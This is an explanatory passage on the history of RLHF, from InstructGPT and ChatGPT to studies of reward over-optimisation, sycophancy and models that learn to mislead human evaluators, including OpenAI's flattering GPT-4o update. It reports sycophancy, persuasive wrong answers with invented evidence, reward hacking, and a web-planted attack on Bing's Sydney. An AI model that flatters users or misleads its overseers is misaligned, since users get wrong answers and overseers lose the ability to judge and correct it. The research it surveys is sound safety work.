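OpenAI's customers asked for much more than summaries, including advertisements, story ideas, email replies and rap lyrics. GPT-3 often handled these requests badly, because a base model continues text instead of carrying out instructions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if filling out a web page. OpenAI built InstructGPT to fix this, and its response was that people went to the Moon and sent back pictures so that everyone could see them.

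### Three stages and forty labelers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reused the method from the summaries project almost unchanged. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, trained a reward model on people's rankings, and used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how often candidates agreed with the researchers and how well they recognised sensitive content.

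| Stage | What labelers supplied | Training prompts | Share of prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 12,725 | 11% |
| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers | 33,207 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing, since the reward model gave the scores | 31,144 | 100% |

Ranking saved labelers' time, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. But when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model was trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data and began to memorise it. They solved this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training example.

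Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so labelers wrote most of the early prompts, basing some on the uses people had described when applying for the API. OpenAI fine-tuned a first version of InstructGPT on some of the resulting examples and offered it to customers as a beta in early 2021. The researchers then collected the prompts people sent this version through the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where a notice warned users that OpenAI might train on their prompts. These prompts supplied most of the data for the later version.

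### A small model that people preferred to a large one

In the best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when the prompt begins with a few worked examples, but even then labelers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

Labelers judged how well each answer served the person who had asked, and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all, so they could prefer the small model even though it had no more knowledge than GPT-3. The result is evidence that GPT-3 had abilities its users could not easily draw out, which fits Lambert's view that post-training brings out what the base model can already do.

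Ouyang and colleagues also improved on the 2019 evaluation, in which labelers from the same pool had both trained and judged the model. They hired a separate group who had made none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. The test prompts came from customers none of whose requests were used in training. Because prompts written for InstructGPT might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, the researchers also tested prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed. The new labelers came from the same companies as the original ones, so they may have shared some of their habits.

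### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On tasks that should be answered using only the information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are less clear. By an automatic measure, the share of truthful and informative answers from the largest model rose from 25% to 69%. Two of TruthfulQA's creators warned that this measure exaggerated the improvement, and the InstructGPT researchers used human ratings instead. The researchers describe the gain as roughly a doubling in one place and as small but significant in another. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

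InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When one researcher asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories before noting that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers suspected that the model hedged so much because they had told labelers to reward humility.

How toxic InstructGPT's outputs were depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic because it was better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Its average toxicity score was then 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3, on a scale from 0 to 1. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

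During training, labelers put helpfulness ahead of truth and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers put truth and harmlessness first, because those were what they really cared about. Early on, they had also asked labelers whether each output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an output contained violent content or insulted a protected group.

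### Lost skills and a partial remedy

Reinforcement learning made the model worse on several standard tests. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for performance lost by making a model behave as people want. The table gives the largest models' scores out of 100 when the prompt included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
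| DROP, questions that require reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues countered the drop in scores by also training the model, during reinforcement learning, to predict passages from GPT-3's original training data. They used eight such passages for every answer that the reward model scored. This hardly affected how much labelers liked the results. In tests on the smallest model, strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, did not restore the lost scores, even at 100 times the usual size.

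The fix worked less well when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the model with the fix scored 15.2. The supervised model, trained without reinforcement learning, scored 15.8, so most of the loss probably came from training on example answers rather than from RLHF.

The InstructGPT team, which Leike and Lowe led, wanted a low alignment tax for the safety reason Leike had given in DeepMind's 2018 agenda. A company selling the model would also want a low tax, and from this point on the safety and business cases for the research are hard to tell apart.

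### The computing bill beside GPT-3's

Researchers usually measure training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a quadrillion operations a second.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 itself | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 175 billion parameters | 4.9 | 0.13%, or 1/743 |
| Reward model, 6 billion parameters | Under 0.3 (estimate) | Under 0.01% |
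| Reinforcement learning with the remedy, 175 billion parameters | 60 | 1.6%, or 1/61 |

Ouyang and colleagues supplied all the figures except the one for the reward model. That figure is a rough upper limit based on nine answers to every prompt, 2,000 tokens for each prompt and answer together, and the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The three stages total about 65 petaflop/s-days, one fifty-sixth of what GPT-3 took.

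The table omits trial runs and wages, but the researchers say they spent only a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, even counting experiments and data collection. They concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, aligning existing models was a better use of money than building larger ones.

That is good evidence that RLHF itself needed little computing. It is weaker evidence against the funding explanation, because only a group that already had GPT-3 could run the experiment with so little. A university group that wanted to repeat it at full size would first have needed either the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3 or permission to train OpenAI's model.

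### What was new, and what the business supplied

The team made modest claims for its method, describing InstructGPT in its paper as a direct application of RLHF to a broad range of language tasks. The new parts were the rankings, the remedy for lost skills and the use of one fairly small reward model to train a policy nearly 30 times its size. Reward models with 175 billion parameters had proved unstable in training. None of these ideas obviously required a company with customers, although the remedy did require access to GPT-3's training data.

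Before InstructGPT, other researchers had fine-tuned models to follow instructions using FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers' explanation was that the public collections focus on tasks that a program can mark, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which someone has to read and judge.

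This comparison favored InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same source as most of its training prompts. Customers' data may also have mattered less than it seems. Labelers wrote 89% of the training prompts for the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, and that model still did slightly better than the FLAN and T0 models. A team without a product could have paid people to invent varied requests, though it would have been guessing at what users wanted.

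The business also supplied the base model and people to turn research into a service. The manager of OpenAI's applied engineers recalls in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* that the company's Applied group, which brings research to the public, was brand new when he joined in October 2020. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, while the first paper on preference learning for language models, from 2019, has eight.

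Having customers also gave the team a reason to finish. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT, after more than a year in beta, had become the default on the API that January. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Commercial use brought in money and gave the researchers another, quicker way to check their work. They argued that earlier alignment research had been rather abstract, and that putting a model in front of customers gave them clear feedback about what worked.

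A parallel project, *WebGPT* (2021), addressed factual errors. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues used demonstrations and comparisons from contractors to train a model that answers questions using a web browser. The idea came from the safety side. *WebGPT* credits Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project and Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy. At least six of the WebGPT researchers later worked on ChatGPT.

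### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data. Its labelers, or "AI trainers", wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. Trainers also talked to the chatbot. OpenAI picked some of the chatbot's messages at random, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank them to provide data for the reward model. It repeated the cycle of ranking and reinforcement learning several times.

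OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Leike later said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. In his view, OpenAI had made the model more aligned with what people wanted to do with it and easier to access. Schulman had worked on InstructGPT, and according to Christiano, Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at inferring what users meant.

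The product team started small and worked quickly. According to its engineering manager in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Brockman and began trying out ideas, using their own code and cluster of machines. They wanted the atmosphere of a young start-up. By the release, OpenAI's acknowledgements listed more than 80 people. Only one of the 2017 paper's six authors, Leike, is among them, and none of the 2019 paper's eight are, so the method no longer depended on the people who had developed it.

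OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 as a free research preview and asked users to report its faults. One was wordiness, which OpenAI attributed to reward over-optimisation and to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough. OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs but gave no figures in its announcement. *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) reports that, by some estimates, the service had 100 million users by January.

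### Christiano and Habryka on the cause of its success

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was the critic who valued ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion of extra investment. In his comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he called RLHF "approximately the only difference from GPT-3". Christiano instead credited the chat format, easy access and unnoticed progress in the models, and thought supervised training on good dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF.

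Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. Christiano first rejected the $10 billion figure because he thought it was a large share of investment in AI. Habryka explained that he put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano replied that he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much of the increase RLHF had caused.

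The evidence on the base model supports Christiano. GPT-3.5 was a newer series, and he thought it much more capable than the original GPT-3. Habryka also put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, when it was nearly two and a half years. But if Leike is right that similar models had been available for most of 2022, a better base model cannot explain why the excitement began that week. RLHF alone cannot explain it either, because OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default ten months earlier and the public reaction was far smaller. The free chat page was new in November, which is the best evidence for Christiano's emphasis on format and access.

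Habryka's more interesting argument was that marking down bad answers made chatbots easier to control. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers with controversial remarks, and he thought it would have been much harder to prevent this by writing enough good examples. Christiano replied that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were so weak, and that written examples give a developer finer control.

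One point in OpenAI's announcement supports Habryka. In supervised training, the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the person writing the example relies on their own knowledge. If a trainer confidently names an obscure author the model has never come across, the model may learn to name somebody confidently. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers, so it can in principle reward an admission of ignorance. OpenAI conceded that this had not solved the problem, because nothing in the training established which answers were true.

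Christiano also doubted that RLHF's inventors had made much difference to the timing. He expected that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have done the same thing or something equally good. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no ties to the original group.

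### Testing the claims

The InstructGPT experiment offers the best measurements of what reinforcement learning added, though neither man relied on it. The full model beat the supervised model 73.4% of the time and GPT-3 85% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those win rates correspond to score gaps of about 1.0 and 1.7. Reinforcement learning would then account for nearly 60% of the improvement over GPT-3, and the example answers for the rest.

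This split is rough. The same calculation puts GPT-3 with worked examples slightly ahead of the supervised model, but the labelers put it behind. The supervised model also learned mostly from prompts that labelers invented, while the later stages used mostly customers' prompts, so some of RLHF's apparent benefit may come from better data. Still, a 73% win rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation works nearly as well, at least when the model imitates about 13,000 examples of that kind. The win rate doesn't show what a larger set of excellent dialogues could have done, or whether the public would have noticed the difference.

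Christiano pointed to a different comparison, between two models on OpenAI's API. According to commenters who cited OpenAI's index of models, the company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. One commenter who had tried both text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue from its first day, and another thought ChatGPT was about equal to text-davinci-003. These are impressions from individual users, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two API models, including the data for the base model.

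Even a clean comparison would not have settled the dispute, because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human judgements. It learned to copy answers that people liked, while its successor used reinforcement learning to score well on a model of what people like. A small gap between them would mean that reinforcement learning added little, but human ratings might still have been essential to both. The writer known as Gwern added that average accuracy on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, which is what a company worries about before a release.

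In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which users knew as Sydney, became notorious for aggressive replies. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and took it as an example of a chatbot made without RLHF. The claim that it lacked RLHF rests on a guess by Gwern about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter accepted the guess but thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, a fault the commenter had not seen in text-davinci-002 or an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which had used RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted text there for it to find, a form of attack that tests of the API models did not include.

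One participant, who admitted to being poorly informed, suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. This would explain both the small gap between the API models and the trouble at Bing, but it is a conjecture that depends on another conjecture. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's. That would have been a fairer test than Sydney's first weeks, because it would have compared RLHF with a determined attempt to do without it.

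## What a human preference can and cannot verify

Labelers preferred the full InstructGPT model to its supervised version 73% of the time. This is good evidence that they liked its answers more, but people can like an answer that is wrong. If RLHF mostly made answers more pleasing, the first two premises of the argument from RLHF are weaker, because critics have a stronger case that it was never alignment research, and its quick checks tested only part of what the researchers cared about.

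### Four checks, from strongest to weakest

Researchers have mainly used four checks to tell whether RLHF worked. A check is stronger if it measures what they really want from the model, and if it does not depend on the judgements used to train the model.

| Check | Where researchers used it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden true score | Atari games, simulated robots | Goals that nobody can write down |
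| Agreement with careful researchers | Reddit summaries in 2020 | Mistakes and opinions that the researchers share |
| Labelers' win rate | Summaries, InstructGPT | Faults that labelers overlook or even reward |
| Users' ratings | Translated product titles, ChatGPT | The same faults, and whatever else influenced the rating |

The game scores that the 2017 team hid from its agents come first because no labeler produced them, so an agent could not raise its score by impressing people. An exam with an answer key has the same advantage, but both work only when someone already knows the goal or the right answer.

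Checking labelers' choices against those of careful researchers exposes careless work, but it also makes the researchers' opinions the standard. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ChatGPT models showed more political bias after RLHF. The exact cause is unclear, but they point out that OpenAI had selected labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers. In three large language-model projects, labelers agreed with one another or with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. A single reward model treats this disagreement as noise, so it favors the majority's preference.

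Win rates record only which answers labelers prefer, not the researchers' own judgments. The copying summarisers of 2019 had high win rates because their labelers rewarded copying. Win rates also don't measure how much better one answer is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a person always judges one type of action to be worth 1. The person judges a second type to be worth 10 when they recognise its value, which happens 40% of the time, and worth nothing otherwise. They would prefer the first type in 60% of comparisons, although the second is worth at least 4 on average.

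Users' ratings come last because users have no training in judging answers and may be reacting to something else, as eBay's customers probably were. But users know what they wanted, which a labeler has to guess, and a company can collect their ratings at almost no cost.

### How hard to push a reward model

The 2020 summaries project showed that training too hard against a reward model eventually makes the output worse. Measuring that decline precisely would have taken a very large number of human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

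Their stand-in was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model and whose score they defined as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. This gave them a hidden true score for a task that normally has none, much as the synthetic oracle had done in the Atari work.

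They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R closely followed two simple curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

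Here α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain there is 1. At d = 4 the gain is zero, but someone who could see only the proxy's score would think the model was still improving.

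Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after seeing them. They were less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near the starting model, where its slope is infinite, which is impossible.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. In the invented example, halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Over-optimisation was no worse with a larger language model, which started from a higher score, gained less and peaked at about the same distance.

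In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

A proxy's score and the true score may separate for two reasons. First, when a model picks the answers with the highest scores, it partly picks answers that the proxy has overrated by chance. Under simple assumptions, this slows the gain in the true score but never reverses it. Second, optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from, which is probably why the true score can eventually fall. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even after extra length has stopped helping.

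This alignment research moved quickly because it had a number to improve. But the experiment assumed that the gold model's judgement was correct. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation, because real labels can differ from what people intend and their set-up could not measure that difference. A larger reward model reproduces the labels more accurately, including the mistaken ones.

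Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies with up to 4 billion parameters. The gain grew roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 would therefore raise the achievable gain by only about 35%, even with no limit on KL divergence. Training harder without more data soon stops helping, and spending more on labels of the same kind brings sharply diminishing returns. This study also relied on a gold model, so it doesn't show whether the labels were right.

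### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users when they are wrong, is the best-studied case of labels that depart from what people want. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. One of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the researchers replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

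To find out whether human judgements encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had chosen. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and the two conflict only when the user is wrong. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

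*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) showed how a small preference for agreement can grow during training. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction. With a KL penalty of β = 1, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 2.7, so the model endorses the belief 54% of the time. If corrections score one point higher instead, the figure falls to 14%. A model that almost never endorses false beliefs before training will change very little.

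They then measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction. For each question on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring response increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

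Over-optimisation and sycophancy need different remedies. A better reward model reduces over-optimisation because it follows the labels more closely. But if labellers favour answers that agree with them, following their labels more closely preserves the sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reflects what people prefer, and is not simply a failure to learn their preferences. They also conjecture that it will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, because that person may share the mistake. This applies to companies that train on their users' ratings.

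Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Casper and colleagues observed that base models could be sycophantic too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 versions of openly available models from base model to release. Base models seldom abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every post-trained version did so at least some of the time. Some of those versions had only supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF can't be solely responsible. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

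It isn't clear how serious this problem is. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers have labeled responses sycophantic without studying how people perceive them. It can also be sensible for a model to change its answer when a user objects, since the user sometimes knows better.

### Answers that are more convincing and no more correct

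*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the outputs people approve of are correct, using two tasks with answer keys. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question and 10 programming students ten minutes per program, and paid both groups more for correct verdicts. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

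For the questions, the researchers trained two reward models, one on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. In all three experiments, correctness barely changed.

| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
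| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the specialised reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the result.

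The models were better at defending wrong answers after RLHF. Before the training, a model arguing for a wrong choice often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented, including statistics, was more persuasive. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program for the same problem was clearly laid out and passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the first test a student tried.

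The programming result is less directly about human preferences than the other two, because there were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest official tests. They justified this by showing that the reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors.

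When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model did improve at the task, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests the problem was mainly the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on these models.

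Developers usually notice a bad reward by reading a few outputs, which would have exposed the 2019 sign error in seconds. Wen and colleagues argue that this safeguard fails here because the arguments that convince human evaluators can also convince developers.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that showed the public what happens when approval outranks other checks. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

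OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed review:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
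| A release test for sycophancy | OpenAI did not have one |

The experts had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against good numbers. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it measured the user trial partly by the same buttons. This made users' approval less informative, because if people press thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and testing. The 2019 summaries had the same weakness on a far smaller scale. OpenAI believed that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It described this as an early assessment, so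 it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could tell that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. The fault was quick to detect after release, when feedback was most direct and exposure was greatest. The update also plainly failed by the company's own standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published model specification has a whole section against sycophancy.

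Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good. Such a test is not especially hard to build, since Sharma's group had published one 18 months earlier.

### Is better RLHF the same as better alignment?

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones, though they admit that the line between the two is blurred. Researchers could address the tractable problems by improving RLHF, for example by choosing labelers more carefully. Solving the fundamental ones would require a different method.

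Several of the fundamental problems that Casper and colleagues identify concern the limits of human judgement. People can't reliably evaluate work that is too difficult for them. In one study they cite, people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. A reward model learns what people approve of, so a policy can score well by misleading them. Other problems would remain even if every judgement were right. A single reward can't represent a society whose members want different things, and a policy trained on perfect rewards may still learn the wrong goal and pursue it in new situations. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend using RLHF as one safety measure among several, preferably ones that fail in different ways.

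Some critics go further and argue that RLHF makes alignment harder by covering up problems. They say it trains away only the behaviour that looks bad, so the problems that remain look like good behaviour and developers may feel safe when they are not. Experiments by Wen's team give this objection some support, since their models appeared to improve without becoming more accurate.

Christiano answers the critics in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because evaluating the consequences of an AI system's actions is hard, and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But it was hard to interest other researchers in how the method would eventually fail when nobody had yet made it work. More ambitious proposals, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, also need a way to learn from judgements that are hard to obtain,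 so he saw RLHF as a first step towards them.

He also doubts that RLHF hides much. Researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately use weak evaluators and then check the results with stronger ones. He thinks that if nobody had developed RLHF, developers would have patched the obvious faults in cruder ways and probably adopted it later anyway.

The study of misleading answers fits his defence surprisingly well. Its hurried evaluators were the weak judges, its answer keys were the strong ones, and nobody could have run the experiment without a working version of RLHF. His reply is more convincing about research than about products, because a company looking at its approval ratings may still miss a problem that scientists can study. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots before the GPT-4o update, but their work was not yet part of its release process.

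Christiano himself rejects the idea that every advance in RLHF is an advance in alignment. He wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as a model giving wrong answers that its overseers can't detect. He also concedes that most of the benefits he claims for the early research would not be real if the approach of training on human evaluations proved unworkable. He considers that unlikely but treats parts of the question as open, including whether models would learn to behave well only until they had a chance to misbehave.

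### How far the first two premises hold

The first premise, that RLHF was alignment research, is true if research is classified by its aim. The results also give it some support, because a base model that ignores a request is failing to do what its user wants, and RLHF made that failure much less common. The premise is doubtful only if alignment research has to make progress on the hardest cases, where people can't tell whether the system has done well. The early work built a tool for studying those cases but didn't solve them.

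More funding did not make user approval a safer guide for judging a model. By April 2025 OpenAI had billions of dollars in backing from Microsoft, yet it released the flattering GPT-4o update because users in the trial had liked it. The episode is weaker evidence about RLHF in particular, because OpenAI trained the model on reward signals from various sources.

The second premise, that researchers could check the results quickly, is true of only some results. They could quickly tell whether an agent had learned a known goal, whether people preferred one model's answers to another's, and whether a policy had over-optimised its reward model. They could also test for a known fault such as copying or flattery, but they had to suspect it first, and in both 2019 and 2025 the approval figures gave them little reason to. Correctness took longer to check, even in the favourable conditions of a reading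 test. An evaluator could approve a wrong answer in three minutes, but producing the answer key that revealed the mistake took three to five people working without a time limit.

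## What commercial money bought after ChatGPT

RLHF became an industry standard in 2023, in the sense that most leading developers used it routinely and could readily buy the labour and tools it required. The money that followed ChatGPT bought far more human judgements than the early teams had collected, but some of the most important new ideas came from elsewhere. By 2025 developers were also paying for a kind of training that needs no human preferences.

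### When RLHF became standard

Three companies had used RLHF on conversational models before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had built InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described a general-purpose assistant from Anthropic, where Amodei and Brown from the 2017 team now worked. DeepMind had Sparrow, which could look up evidence through Google Search before answering. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) presented Sparrow as a test of the paper's methods and warned that Sparrow's rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use. Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team, was a co-author.

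RLHF still had rivals in 2022. Bai and colleagues point out that Google's chatbot LaMDA instead learned from people's absolute ratings through supervised training. The next year OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, and in July Meta described five successive RLHF versions of its chat model in *Llama 2* (2023). By then four leading developers had trained models this way, so mid-2023 is a reasonable date for when RLHF passed the first test. Three of the four had started before ChatGPT, so the commercial rush better explains RLHF's spread through the rest of the industry than its adoption by the leaders.

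OpenAI was already hiring labelers through Scale AI in 2019, but the tools took longer to appear. By mid-2023, researchers could download free software for RLHF, such as the TRLX library, and Meta's team could list seven public collections of preference data. A newcomer no longer had to build everything alone, as Rahtz had done in 2018.

### The market in human judgement

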